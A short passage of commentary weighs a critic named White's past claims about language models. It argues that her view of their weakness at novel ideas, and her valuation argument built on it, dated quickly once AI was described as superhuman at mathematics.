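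White's approach was better than Gerard's slogan, but some of her conclusions went out of date quickly. She wrote that language models were not good at novel ideas and could at best produce a mixture of other people's thinking. By December 2026 Noah Smith was describing AI as superhuman at mathematics, where new ideas matter a great deal. White also argued that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a technology that is only "kind of useful". That argument about valuation depends on what the tools could do when she tried them, so a critic using it now would have to repeat the tests.
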